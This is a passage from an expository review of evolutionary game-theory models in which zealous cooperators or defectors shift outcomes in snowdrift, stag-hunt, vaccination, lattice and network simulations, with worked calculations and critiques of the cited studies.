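The Moran rule never crosses the turning point because its selection is too weak, even at its maximum, w = 1. Near the even mix, a small payoff gap affects copying at w = 1 as much as it does under the Fermi rule at β = 1.33. Putting β = 1.33 into the formula gives exactly one extra cooperator per zealot, as before.

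Nakajima and Masuda also consider a version of the Moran rule in which fitness is an exponential function of payoff, with no upper limit on the strength of selection. The resting points are then the same as under the Fermi rule, and the reversal appears at the same β. How much weight a rule lets agents give to payoffs therefore matters more than how they pick a role model. Doubling every payoff in the game would move the reversal to β = 2.

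### Vaccination as a test

Vaccination has the structure of a snowdrift game if people think mainly about costs and risks. Getting vaccinated is costly or unpleasant, and it is most worthwhile when few others have done it. Once enough people are immune, a disease no longer spreads easily, and this herd immunity protects the unvaccinated. People who always get vaccinated are zealous cooperators, and Cardillo and Masuda suggest that they would lead others not to bother.

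*The Impacts of Subsidy Policies on Vaccination Decisions in Contact Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2012) simulates nearly this situation with 2,000 agents. Each agent compares the cost of vaccination with its risk of infection, which it judges by how many of its contacts are unvaccinated. The difference determines its probability of vaccinating, and it doesn't copy anyone. Suppose an agent has six contacts and the vaccine costs half as much as an infection. If none of the contacts is vaccinated, the agent puts its risk at 70% and vaccinates with probability 0.73. If three are, it puts its risk at 45% and the probability drops to 0.44.

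Zhang and colleagues then gave free vaccinations to randomly chosen agents, who stayed vaccinated whatever the others did. As free vaccinations increased, the other agents vaccinated less, so total vaccination rose little. Spending the money on a discount for everyone worked better. When the vaccine cost as much as an infection, a 50% discount cut the share of agents infected from about 65% to 15%.

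The ranking of the two policies reverses when agents imitate. In *Statistical physics of vaccination*, Wang, Bauch and colleagues (2016) review simulations in which people copy their neighbours according to payoff. Free vaccination produces higher coverage than the discount in these simulations, because neighbours copy the recipients and clusters of vaccinated people form around them. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the recipients, who pay nothing and so look more successful than people who paid. But Wang and colleagues report that committed vaccinators, who never reconsider, also raise uptake among others, and that committed non-vaccinators worsen epidemics when people live on a regular grid.

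Refusal can spread in the same way. In *Social Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Driven by Vaccine Effectiveness and Beliefs* (2025), 2% of a simulated population permanently overestimate the cost of vaccination. People with neutral views copy their refusal, and high vaccination levels become fragile. These 2% are not quite zealots, because their neighbours can still persuade them to get vaccinated. The damage is much smaller if their beliefs can change as well.

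The models were almost bound to agree with the theory, since their designers chose whether agents copy or calculate. Experiments with people can show which is closer to real behaviour. In *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, Ibuka, Li and colleagues (2014) had 269 students play 24 rounds of a vaccination game in groups of eight to ten, with money at stake. After each round, the players learned how many others had vaccinated. The estimated probability that a player would vaccinate fell by 19 percentage points as the others' vaccination rate in the previous round rose from zero to 100%.

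This is weak offsetting. In one of the game's settings, a player who wanted to lose as few points as possible should have vaccinated if a tenth of the group did, but not if a fifth did. The average vaccination rate in the experiment was 53%. By a rough calculation, if a fifth of a large population always vaccinated and the rest reacted as these students did, the rate among the rest would fall to about 51%. Full offsetting would lower it to 41%.

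Outside such games, people are often more likely to get vaccinated when others do. Hoffmann, Mosquera and Chadi (2025), in *Vaccines at Work*, ran a field experiment during a flu vaccination campaign at a bank in Ecuador. They randomly assigned employees to appointments during the working week or on a Saturday, and the weekday appointments roughly doubled uptake. By chance, some work units had more weekday appointments than others, and employees in those units were more likely to get vaccinated. Only about 2% of Ecuadorians had a flu vaccination, so colleagues' vaccinations offered little protection, and the researchers found no sign that these vaccinations improved anyone else's health. The payoff effect was therefore close to zero and did not offset the imitation effect. Colleagues may also have encouraged one another or gone together, which is not quite the copying that the models assume.

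Both effects may be at work in an online experiment reported in *Bandwagoning, free‐riding and heterogeneity in influenza vaccine decisions* (Galizzi, Lau and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave 1,365 adults in the United Kingdom either a figure between 10% and 95% for flu vaccination coverage around them or no figure. The intention to get vaccinated rose with the stated coverage up to 75% and then levelled off or declined, though even at 95% it was no lower than in the group that received no figure. Galizzi and colleagues explain this with a formula in which higher coverage makes following the norm more satisfying and staying unvaccinated less risky. The lower risk corresponds to the payoff effect. The added satisfaction resembles the imitation effect, although people here respond to a reported majority rather than to individuals they meet.

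None of these experiments included participants instructed to always vaccinate, so they test the two effects but not zealots themselves. They suggest that people offset others' vaccinations less than they would if they followed only payoffs, and that committed vaccinators are more likely to raise uptake where coverage is low than where it is high.

Vaccination may also often not be a snowdrift game. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* argues that, depending on the disease, the vaccine and social norms, it can instead resemble a game in which people do best by acting alike. *Co-evolution of Vaccination Behavior and Perceived Vaccination Risk* (2022) describes how the snowdrift game can turn into this one. If people's fear of the vaccine changes along with their behaviour, a population with high uptake and little fear stays that way, and so does one with low uptake and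 much fear. The result resembles a stag hunt, so people who always vaccinate give others both an example to copy and a reason to copy it.

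## The stag hunt and the critical mass of zealots

In the stag hunt, adding zealous cooperators a few at a time may have almost no effect until their number reaches a certain level, at which point a few more lead everyone to cooperate. The critical mass is the smallest share of zealots that moves the adaptive agents from one stable outcome to the other. Unless stated otherwise, the payoffs in this section are R = 1, S = −0.5, T = 0.5 and P = 0, so the payoff gap Δ is c − 0.5.

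The jump occurs because, in the stag hunt, unlike the snowdrift game, each new cooperator makes cooperating more rewarding for the others. Once enough agents cooperate, cooperation keeps spreading on its own. Without zealots, the tipping point between full defection and full cooperation is where half the population cooperates.

### How zealots move the tipping point

Suppose first that agents choose whichever action currently earns more. Cooperation earns more once half of all agents cooperate, and zealous cooperators count towards that half. In a population of 100 with 20 zealous cooperators, only 30 of the 80 adaptive agents need to cooperate, so the tipping point is x = 30/80 = 0.375. If the 20 zealots defect instead, 50 of the 80 have to cooperate, and the tipping point is 0.625. The formulas are the same as for offsetting in the snowdrift game, (0.5 − z)/(1 − z) with zealous cooperators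 and 0.5/(1 − z) with zealous defectors, but in the stag hunt the population moves away from these values instead of towards them.

If 40 of the 80 adaptive agents cooperate at the start, the outcome depends on the kind of zealot. With zealous cooperators, 60 of the 100 agents cooperate, which makes cooperating the better choice, so the other 40 adaptive agents join in. With zealous defectors, only 40 of the 100 cooperate, and all of them switch to defecting. But if 60 of the 80 cooperate at the start, all 80 end up cooperating with either kind of zealot, because 60 is above both tipping points. A small difference in the number of zealots can therefore change x by 100 percentage points or not at all, depending on how many adaptive agents cooperate at the start.

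When zealous cooperators make up half the population, the tipping point reaches x = 0 and the defecting outcome disappears. Cooperating then gives the higher payoff even if no adaptive agent cooperates yet. Likewise, the cooperative outcome disappears when zealous defectors make up half. *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule for agents that follow payoffs: zealous cooperators remove the defecting outcome when their share exceeds the tipping point, and zealous defectors remove the cooperative outcome when the remaining agents are too few to reach the tipping point.

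The two critical masses are equal here only because the tipping point is one half. In general, the tipping point is c = −S/(1 − T − S). If hunting a stag alone has a lower payoff, S = −1, it rises to two thirds. Zealous cooperators must then make up two thirds of the population to guarantee cooperation, while zealous defectors need only one third to rule it out.

Smaller numbers of zealots can still matter if agents sometimes choose at random. Huang and colleagues add such noise and calculate how long a population stuck in defection takes to cross the tipping point by chance. With the payoffs used here, this time is proportional to exp[(0.5 − z)²/σ²] in their formula, where σ measures the size of the random fluctuations. At σ = 0.1, adding zealous cooperators at z = 0.2 lowers the exponent from 25 to 9 and shortens the time by a factor of about nine million.

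### Why copying lowers the critical mass

Agents that copy others need fewer zealots, since zealots also serve as role models. Under the Fermi rule, the payoff gap multiplies the odds of copying a cooperator by exp(βΔ). Cooperators of both kinds, a share c of the population, are there to be copied, but only the adaptive ones, a share c − z, can switch to defection. The population is therefore at rest when c × exp(βΔ) = c − z, or

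z = c{1 − exp[β(c − 0.5)]}.

This is Cardillo and Masuda's published equation, rewritten in terms of total cooperation. Full cooperation is also a resting point. The table gives the other solutions for zealous cooperators at β = 10, converted to x.

| Zealot fraction z | Low resting point | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0.2% | 42% |
| 0.20 | 1.5% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 20% |
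| 0.27 | 8% | 13% |
| 0.28 | none | none |

A population that starts in defection settles at the low resting point, where a few adaptive agents cooperate because they have copied a zealot but soon switch back to defecting. As zealots are added, this resting point rises and the tipping point falls. At z = 0.272 the two meet, where x is about 11%, and both vanish. x then rises unchecked from 11% to 100%. Mathematicians call this merging of a stable and an unstable equilibrium a saddle-node bifurcation.

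When the tipping point is one half, swapping cooperation and defection leaves the equation unchanged, so zealous defectors have the same critical mass as zealous cooperators. At z = 0.2 they raise the tipping point to 70%, and above 0.272 they turn a population in which everybody cooperated to defection. The defection can last after the zealots leave.

Weaker selection lowers the critical mass because the imitation effect has less resistance to overcome. By the same equation, the critical mass is 5.6% of the population at β = 1 and 45% at β = 100, close to the half that strict payoff-followers need. Cardillo and Masuda observed no critical mass effect at β = 100, where the population kept both outcomes, but their equation does produce one if zealots are common enough. At β = 0, the model is a voter model and any share of zealots is sufficient.

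Zealots on both sides can remove both outcomes. Kitching and colleagues show that coordination games with enough zealots of each kind have a single equilibrium in the middle. Under the Fermi rule, with equal numbers of zealous cooperators and defectors, this happens when zealots make up more than β/(4 + β) of the population. At β = 1 the threshold is 20%, and above it half the adaptive agents end up cooperating wherever the population starts.

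### The published thresholds

Cardillo and Masuda simulated 10,000 agents at β = 10, with 50 runs for each number of zealots. Each agent played an average of about ten games per round. The adaptive agents hardly cooperated until zealots made up about 15% of the population, when their cooperation jumped to 100%. In simulations with 1,000 agents, similar jumps appeared throughout the range of payoffs that define a stag hunt.

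For infinite populations, they report threshold densities of about 0.4 at β = 10 and 0.08 at β = 1. Solving their equation more exactly gives 0.37 and 0.059. These densities are not directly comparable with the 0.15, which is a fraction.

| Setting | Reported threshold | Counted per | Fraction z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardillo and Masuda, simulations, β = 10 | 0.15 | whole population | 0.15 |
| Cardillo and Masuda, equations, β = 10 | 0.4 | adaptive agents | 0.29 (exact solution 0.27) |
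| Cardillo and Masuda, equations, β = 1 | 0.08 | adaptive agents | 0.07 (exact solution 0.06) |
| Nakajima and Masuda, coordination game, w = 1 | 0.21 | adaptive agents | 0.17 |
| Kitching and colleagues, same game | 0.17 | whole population | 0.17 |

At β = 10, the simulations and the equations still differ after the units are converted, and starting conditions may explain part of the difference. Enough zealots to meet the threshold in the equations guarantee cooperation from any start, but fewer can be enough for full cooperation if some adaptive agents already cooperate. At z = 0.15 and β = 10, the tipping point in the equation is 37%, so a population that began above that level would end in full cooperation. In any case, the 15% and 27% figures measure different quantities.

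The threshold also depends on the update rule. For agents that copy in proportion to payoff, Cardillo and Masuda report two conflicting threshold densities of zealots. Their text gives 0.3 for any selection strength, while a table gives 0.06 for w = 0.49, the strongest selection they used. Their equation supports the lower figure and makes the threshold vary with selection strength, falling to 0.007 at w = 0.1.

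### The wait in finite populations

Defection can last forever in an infinite population if the zealous cooperators are below the critical mass, but in a finite population they always bring about full cooperation eventually. Nakajima and Masuda calculate how long this takes on average for agents who follow the Moran rule in a coordination game. Two agents earn 1 each if they choose the same action and nothing if they don't, so R and P are both 1 and, unlike in the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is no better than mutual defection.

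As in the prisoner's dilemma, the wait grows either as N ln N or roughly exponentially in N, the number of adaptive agents. The fast case applies when selection is weaker than a critical strength, which for a zealot density of y is

8y(1 + y)/[1 + 4y(1 + y)].

This is 0.08 at y = 0.01, 0.35 at y = 0.05 and 0.61 at y = 0.1. It reaches 1, the strongest selection the rule allows, at y = (√2 − 1)/2, or about 0.21. With more zealots than that, the fast case always holds.

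In the slow case, at y = 0.1 and w = 1, doubling the adaptive population from 100 to 200 multiplies the wait by more than a hundred million. In the fast case, the same doubling multiplies it by about 2.3. On the boundary between the two cases, the wait grows as N to the power 1.5.

Nakajima and Masuda illustrate the slow case with 200 adaptive agents and 40 zealots, so y is 0.2 and the critical selection strength is 48/49. Selection at w = 1 is therefore slightly too strong. The population quickly reaches a resting point with about 20 adaptive cooperators, spends most of its time getting from there to a tipping point at about 40, and then moves on to full cooperation with little delay. The barrier between the two points is low in this example, so 200 agents still cross it fairly soon.

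Without zealots, a population playing the same game quickly settles on one action or the other. With fewer zealous cooperators than the critical mass, the population is certain to reach full cooperation eventually, but if it starts in defection, it may stay near defection for an extremely long time. In practice, a large population below the critical mass stays near defection, and the infinite-population equations describe it well.

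Kitching and colleagues confirm this for a population of 100. They found that the critical mass in infinite populations was close to the share of zealots at which a finite population's most common state before consensus is the one right next to consensus. In their game, agents earn α when they match and 1 − α when they don't. With α = 1, which is Nakajima and Masuda's game at w = 1, the critical mass is 3 − 2√2, or 17% of the population. This is the density of 0.21 expressed as a share of the whole population. With α = 0.75, matching matters less and 10% is enough. The game is symmetric, so the same shares of zealous defectors would end cooperation.

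### Stag hunts with many players

Many hunts need several people but not the whole group. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) models this with groups in which each cooperator makes a contribution. If the number of cooperators reaches a threshold, the contributions are multiplied by a factor F and the result is shared equally among all members of the group. Below the threshold, nobody gets anything. The simplest version is three people in a boat that needs two rowers.

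Take a cost of 1 and F = 2.4, so that once at least two people row, each rower adds 0.8 to everybody's payoff. If nobody else rows, rowing costs 1 and achieves nothing. If one other person rows, joining in earns 0.6 instead of zero. If both others row, sitting back earns 1.6 and rowing only 1.4. The game is a stag hunt while rowers are scarce and turns into a snowdrift game when they are common. When groups form at random, the payoff gap is

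Δ = 3.2c − 2.4c² − 1,

which is zero when half the population cooperates and again when five sixths do. The lower value is a tipping point, or barrier. The higher one is a stable mix, where a population that has crossed the barrier comes to rest.

In *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) added zealous cooperators to games of this kind. They found that a minority of zealots lowers the barrier to cooperation but also lowers the level at which cooperation settles. In the boat example, both effects can arise if agents follow payoffs alone, because zealous cooperators count toward both the half needed to cross the barrier and the five sixths at which rowing stops being worthwhile.

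| Zealous cooperators z | Barrier (x) | Final level (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 72% |
| 0.5 | none | 67% |

Total cooperation still settles at five sixths in every row, because the adaptive agents offset the zealots just as they do in the snowdrift game. Zealous defectors have the opposite effects. At z = 0.1 they make cooperation harder to start, raising the barrier to 56%, but they also raise its final level among the adaptive agents to 93%.

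Dong and colleagues also report that zealots can create two new attractors in infinite populations, full cooperation and a stable mix of cooperators and defectors, in addition to the outcomes known from the game without zealots. Something similar happens with payoff-following agents. Once zealots exceed the barrier, the defecting outcome disappears and only the upper one remains. In the boat example, the upper outcome is a mix. If F is larger than the group size, cooperating remains the better choice above the barrier, so the upper outcome is full cooperation.

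Whether the final level falls depends on how much agents copy. In the boat under the Fermi rule, a small number of zealous cooperators lowers it only when β is above about 9. Below that, the imitation effect outweighs the offsetting and the final level rises. The turning point is higher than the 4 found for the snowdrift game in the previous section because adaptive defectors are scarce near the boat's stable mix, which limits the offsetting.

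Dong and colleagues show that the same zealots can both help and harm cooperation in one game. This revises a simple reading of Masuda's work on the prisoner's dilemma, that zealous cooperators promote cooperation in randomly mixing populations, to which the snowdrift game had already shown an exception. Whether the help outweighs the harm depends on the state of the population. A population stuck in defection gains a great deal if zealots get it over the barrier, even if cooperation then settles at 79% rather than 83%. A population that already cooperates gains only some protection against falling back from the lower barrier.

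In finite populations, Dong and colleagues find that the double effect largely persists when the population is very large. In smaller populations, zealots either have little effect or consistently raise cooperation. Pacheco and colleagues' model, which has no zealots, may partly explain why size matters. With groups of ten, a threshold of five and F = 8, the barrier and the stable mix exist only above a critical population size. Below that size, defectors always get a higher payoff than cooperators, so there is no stable mix for zealots to erode.

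Huang and colleagues tested a many-player stag hunt with agents that reason instead of copying. The agents moved around a 20-by-20 grid with three stags and 20 hares. An agent could catch a hare alone for a reward of 1. Catching a stag required a minimum number of hunters in the same place and was worth 5 per required hunter. Adaptive agents watched the others' movements, inferred their targets and planned accordingly, while zealous cooperators always went for a stag.

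When a stag required two hunters, adding zealots lowered the group's earnings, since the adaptive agents could coordinate without them. When it required three or four, a few zealots helped but too many did harm. With five or six, every additional zealot helped. With seven or more, zealots improved the group's earnings only once they reached a critical mass. When three hunters were required, groups that had ten steps needed a much larger share of zealots to do well than groups that had 50, because the adaptive agents had less time to work out what the zealots were doing.

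These earnings include the zealots' own, so they do not measure x directly. A group can earn less because its zealots chase stags that others are about to catch, even if the adaptive agents cooperate as much as before. The critical mass at high thresholds is easier to interpret, since a few zealots cannot catch a stag that needs seven hunters unless adaptive agents join them.

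## Zealots on lattices and networks

Without zealots, cooperation dies out in a randomly mixing prisoner's dilemma, so zealous cooperators cannot reduce it. But when agents play only with a few fixed neighbours, adjacent cooperators can earn more than the defectors around them and survive without help, and zealous cooperators can hinder them.

### How clusters of cooperators grow

On a square lattice, each agent plays with the four agents beside it and copies only them. Hong Zhang (2022), in *Effects of stubborn players and noise on the evolution of cooperation*, simulates a lattice of 100 by 100 agents, with opposite edges joined so that every agent has four neighbours. For each cooperating neighbour, a cooperator gets a payoff of 1 and a defector gets b. Games with defecting neighbours give a payoff of 0. Each agent adds up the payoffs from its four games, then copies the neighbour with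 the highest total if that total is higher than its own. Selection is therefore very strong, although agents also pick a behaviour at random with a probability of 0.1% or 1%.

| Cooperating neighbours | Cooperator earns | Defector earns at b = 1.3 | Defector earns at b = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

Defectors earn more in every row, but cooperators in a cluster have more cooperating neighbours than the defectors outside it. On the straight edge of a large cluster, a cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defector facing it has only one, so it earns 1.3 and switches to cooperation. The defectors on either side of this new cooperator now earn 2.6, which is less than 3, so they also switch and the edge moves outwards.

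A defector with three cooperating neighbours is harder to convert. At b = 1.3 it earns 3.9, while the cooperators next to it earn at most 3, since each has at least one defecting neighbour. Those cooperators usually don't copy it either, because they also have cooperating neighbours that earn 4. When b exceeds 4/3, the defector earns more than any cooperator can (4.2 against 4 at b = 1.4), and its neighbours start to copy it.

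Simulations that start with cooperators and defectors placed at random typically go through two phases. Wang, Kokubo and colleagues call these the enduring and expanding periods in *Insight into the so-called spatial reciprocity*. In the enduring period, defectors exploit the scattered cooperators, and few cooperators survive outside compact clusters. In the expanding period, the surviving clusters grow. Network reciprocity is biologists' term for the advantage cooperators gain from their position. It is one of five mechanisms that support cooperation, and Shela and Arefin add zealots to the list in *Social viscosity with zealots*.

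Starting with more cooperators does not always lead to more cooperation. In *Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior*, Shigaki, Wang and colleagues (2013) simulated 10,000 agents on a similar lattice, each copying the best earner in its neighbourhood. Cooperation peaked when about 15% of the agents cooperated at the start. With fewer initial cooperators, defection took over in most runs. With 85%, many small clusters of cooperators survived the enduring period but then blocked one another's growth, leaving gaps where defectors could exploit the clusters on both sides.

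Single cooperators near a cluster, called "satellites", can cause the same problem. In the simulations of *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a rectangular block of at least three by three cooperators is always stable if it has no defectors inside and no satellites nearby. An ordinary satellite soon copies a defector and disappears, but a zealous cooperator remains a satellite forever.

### How zealots stop the growth

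Zhang fixed some randomly chosen agents as zealous cooperators and others as zealous defectors, for example 250 or 500 of each, and measured cooperation only among the remaining agents. Both kinds of zealot reduced cooperation, and zealous cooperators reduced it more.

At b = 1.3, zealous cooperators on their own had no effect during the enduring period, but the more of them there were, the lower the level cooperation recovered to in the expanding period. Zealous defectors on their own slowed the recovery, but they lowered the final level of cooperation only when zealous cooperators were also present.

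When the temptation to defect, b, was 1.4, either kind of zealot alone lowered the final level of cooperation. With 250 zealous cooperators and 500 zealous defectors, together 7.5% of the population, the expanding period disappeared. Enough zealous cooperators alone had the same effect. Zhang concludes that at high temptation a mixed minority of less than 10% can eliminate cooperation among the adaptive agents. When b was below 1.25, zealots of either kind did little harm to cooperation.

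Snapshots of the lattice show why zealous cooperators do more damage. Defectors settle around them and exploit them, and together they form a barrier that clusters of cooperators cannot cross. Suppose a defector stands between a zealous cooperator and the advancing edge of a cluster. It has one cooperating neighbour in the cluster and another beside it that has just switched to cooperation. At b = 1.3, it would earn 2.6 without the zealot and switch too. With the zealot as a third cooperating neighbour, it earns 3.9 and remains a defector. At b = 1.4, it earns 4.2, so the cooperators next to it may defect as well.

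A zealous defector gives its neighbours no payoff, but it blocks only its own site, so a cluster of cooperators can grow around it. Once surrounded by four cooperators, it earns 5.2 at b = 1.3, and one of them copies it. Each of the two defectors then has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3.9. The cooperators around them also have cooperating neighbours that earn 4, so they keep cooperating and the group of defectors stops growing. At b = 1.4, the two defectors earn 4.2 each, and the group keeps growing. This fits the finding that zealous defectors alone lower the final level of cooperation at b = 1.4 but not at b = 1.3.

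Obstacles alone may even help cooperation. *Disordered Environments in Spatial Games* studies a lattice with some empty sites. These sites hold cluster boundaries in place, yet they can raise the share of cooperators by almost 40% when b is between 4/3 and 3/2. Defectors cannot exploit empty sites, which supports the view that zealous cooperators do harm mainly by sustaining defectors.

In simulations published in 2016, where the only zealots were cooperators, they destroyed cooperation instead of boosting it, especially on lattice-like networks, where everyone has a similar number of neighbours. Zhang extended this work in 2022 by comparing zealous cooperators with zealous defectors, and found that the two kinds reinforce each other. Both studies trace the harm to how the enduring and expanding periods unfold.

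### When zealots sometimes change their minds

Zhang also let zealots update like everyone else with a small probability μ at each turn. In most cases, a μ slightly above 0.01 was enough to bring cooperation among the adaptive agents close to its level without zealots. The initial mix of zealots then hardly affected the final level. Zealous cooperators outside the clusters eventually turned into defectors and no longer supported the defectors around them.

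The one exception was that a very small μ slightly lowered cooperation when all the zealots began as defectors. Some of these zealots may have become almost permanent cooperators, which do more harm on this lattice.

Zhang suggests that this kind of noise protects real societies from extremists. The result is weaker than it sounds, because a zealot at μ = 0.01 reconsiders about once every 100 rounds and has no preferred behaviour to return to, which makes it a slow adaptive agent in the long run. Masuda's imperfect zealots, by contrast, keep returning to cooperation, so they would probably still support defectors on a lattice.

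### Lattices with weaker selection

Zealous cooperators can reduce cooperation on a lattice only if clusters of cooperators would survive without them. Si and colleagues also placed their mostly cooperative bots at random on a lattice of 100,000 agents with eight neighbours each, again with a selection strength of 10. When the gain from defecting was below 0.13, the other players cooperated without bots, and adding bots reduced their cooperation. Above 0.13, clusters could not survive without bots. Adding bots raised cooperation slightly, but it stayed below 10% even when half the agents were bots. When selection strength fell below about 1, bots raised cooperation, as they do under random mixing.

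In another version of the model, agents copied another agent's probability of cooperating instead of its last action. The bots cooperated 90% of the time, so they were not zealots. They now raised cooperation even under strong selection, because a bot that happened to defect against cooperating neighbours earned a lot that round, and others then copied its 90% probability of cooperating.

Booker and colleagues found no harm from zealous cooperators on a 50-by-50 lattice with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. Their always-cooperating AI agents produced high cooperation at β = 0.1 but did only a little to prevent complete defection at β = 5. Defection was expected there without the AI agents, so this result is compatible with Zhang's, where strong clusters were already growing.

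The number of neighbours also matters. *Cooperation in regular lattices* (2022) shows that cooperators on a cluster's border survive only if support from cooperators inside it offsets their losses to defectors, and that clusters withstand more kinds of invasion when each agent has more neighbours. The amount of harm in Zhang's simulations may therefore be specific to lattices where each agent has four neighbours.

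### Networks with hubs

In many real networks, a few agents, called hubs, have far more connections than the rest. Cardillo and Masuda tested whether hubs help zealous cooperators, using three kinds of network with 1,000 agents and an average of six neighbours per agent. In the first, every agent had exactly six neighbours. In the second, links were random, so the number of neighbours varied moderately. The third was a Barabási–Albert network, a type often called scale-free, which has hubs because it grows by adding agents that link preferentially to those that already have many links.

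Zealots occupied random positions, all other agents began as defectors, and selection strength was β = 10. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5, zealots had a large effect only on the networks with hubs, where cooperation among the adaptive agents rose markedly once zealots exceeded about 25% of the population. The text gives S = 0.5 for this game, which would make it a snowdrift game, but elsewhere the paper uses S = −0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, and its results across many payoffs show the same rise.

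The rise depends on adding up each agent's payoffs instead of averaging them. Suppose a cooperating hub has 60 neighbours and half of them cooperate. With S = −0.5, it earns 30 from the cooperators and loses 15 to the defectors, for a total of 15. A defector with three neighbours, all cooperating, earns only 4.5, so it is likely to copy the hub. Per game, however, the hub earns 0.25 and the defector 1.5. When Cardillo and Masuda divided each agent's payoff by its number of neighbours, most of the advantage of hubs disappeared. Hubs should therefore help less if people copy those with the most success per relationship rather than the most total success.

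Adding up payoffs also favours cooperating hubs over defecting ones in the long run. If all 60 neighbours copy a cooperating hub, it earns 60. If all the adaptive neighbours copy a defecting hub, it can earn only from zealots, and 15 zealous cooperators would give it 22.5. Zealots therefore limit how far a defecting hub's payoff falls, which may be one reason it takes so many zealots to raise cooperation.

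Results in the other two games changed less. In the snowdrift game, almost everyone on the networks with hubs cooperated when zealots were absent or very rare, and larger numbers of zealots reduced cooperation on all three networks. In the stag hunt, the population jumped to full cooperation at a slightly lower share of zealots than under random mixing.

Booker and colleagues also simulated scale-free networks, with up to 40% AI agents, and saw no comparable rise at β = 5. They describe these results as preliminary. Their game is harsher than Cardillo and Masuda's, because a cooperating hub breaks even only when half its neighbours cooperate, compared with a third in Cardillo and Masuda's game.

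### Truth-tellers and investigators

A network can also change how many zealots it takes for them to backfire. Song and colleagues studied this in a three-strategy game about deception. Deceivers mislead others, truth-tellers are honest but check nothing, and investigators are honest and give up some of their payoff to check what others say. The zealots are AI agents that always play one of the two honest strategies, both of which count as cooperative.

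With the main payoffs, a deceiver gains 0.1 from meeting a truth-teller, an investigator gains 0.15 from meeting a deceiver, and a truth-teller gains 0.25 from meeting an investigator, because the truth-teller avoids the cost of checking. The other player always loses the same amount. Each strategy beats one and loses to another, as in rock-paper-scissors, so without zealots the population keeps cycling among the three.

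The simulations had 900 agents on a square lattice, on a scale-free network or in a fully connected population. Agents on the lattice and the scale-free network averaged about four neighbours. Zealots occupied random positions, and the other agents followed the Fermi rule with a selection strength of 10 and summed payoffs. Each setting had 20 runs of 100,000 rounds, and the results are averages over the last 5,000 rounds.

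Committed truth-tellers increased deception among the adaptive agents over a broad range of densities, whereas committed investigators reduced it and increased truth-telling. The table gives the highest levels Song and colleagues report, which for the scale-free network are the peaks at low density.

| Population | Most deception, with truth-telling zealots | Most truth-telling, with investigating zealots |
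|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 85.1% at z = 0.13 | 66.0% at z = 0.29 |
| Scale-free | 88.8% at z = 0.02 | 74.1% at z = 0.01 |
| Fully connected | about 70% at z = 0.30 | about 80% at z = 0.20 |

Song and colleagues say the backfiring occurs because committed truth-tellers give deceivers permanent victims. The payoffs suggest that adding truth-tellers also weakens investigators, the only strategy that keeps deceivers in check, because truth-tellers gain at investigators' expense. In the fully connected population, deception peaks at 30% truth-telling zealots, the level above which deceivers earn more than investigators. Truth-telling likewise peaks at 20% investigating zealots, above which truth-tellers earn more than deceivers.

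Song and colleagues conclude that zealots work best at intermediate densities, but part of this pattern may come from how they calculated their percentages. Beyond these two thresholds, the payoffs favour one strategy so strongly that nearly every adaptive agent should adopt it. Yet the reported peaks of 70% and 80% exactly match the non-zealot shares of the population. The percentages therefore look like shares of all agents, although the paper describes them as shares of the adaptive ones. If so, the peaks among adaptive agents in the fully connected population are close to 100%, and the decline beyond them only reflects the shrinking number of adaptive agents.

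The same correction would raise the lattice figures to about 98% and 93%. It would barely change the early peaks on the scale-free network, where zealots are only 1% or 2% of the population, so the strong response to a few zealots is probably real. After these peaks the effect weakens and then grows again, reaching a second, lower peak at around z = 0.3.

In the game, investigators never make mistakes. If they sometimes accused honest agents or missed deceivers, committed investigators would have a smaller advantage over committed truth-tellers.

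### Where the zealots stand

All these simulations placed zealots at random, which is a poor arrangement for zealous cooperators on a lattice. If they make up 5% of the population, about 19% of the other agents have at least one of them as a neighbour to exploit. If the 500 zealots in Zhang's lattice instead formed a solid block of 20 by 25, only 90 other agents, fewer than 1%, would border it. Zealots on its straight edges would earn at least 3, so the defectors facing them would switch. The block could grow but never shrink. This prediction follows from the same payoffs that make scattered zealots harmful, but none of the simulations described here tests it.

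Cooperators can also benefit from meeting one another in populations that are not arranged on a lattice. In *Cooperation driven by alike interactions in presence of social viscosity*, Majhi (2023) analyses a mixed population in which agents are more likely to meet others with the same strategy, and adds zealous cooperators and zealous defectors to the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. An AIP news article, *Cooperation in the presence of zealots and assortative interaction* (2023), reports that zealous cooperators raised cooperation among the ordinary players and zealous defectors lowered it. Cooperation also rose when agents of the same kind met more often, with or without zealous defectors.

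This effect can make cooperation earn more than defection, however many zealots there are. If a share a of each agent's meetings is with its own kind and the rest are random, then with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs R = 1, S = −0.5, T = 1.5 and P = 0, cooperators earn 1.5a − 0.5 more than defectors, which is positive when a exceeds one third. Zealous cooperators in such a population often meet other cooperators, whereas isolated ones on a lattice end up surrounded by defectors. This may be why Majhi and Zhang reach opposite conclusions about zealous cooperators.

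In a network with hubs, a hub is the most obvious place for a zealous cooperator. Booker and colleagues expect that placing zealots on hubs could drastically change their results, but they did not test this. Cardillo and Masuda note that in opinion models, choosing zealots by their position in the network can reduce the number needed for consensus. Random placement seldom puts zealots on the largest hubs. When Song and colleagues used 18 zealots among 900 agents, each hub had only a 2% chance of being one. The strong response in their scale-free networks must therefore come mostly from zealots elsewhere, many of them probably neighbours of hubs.

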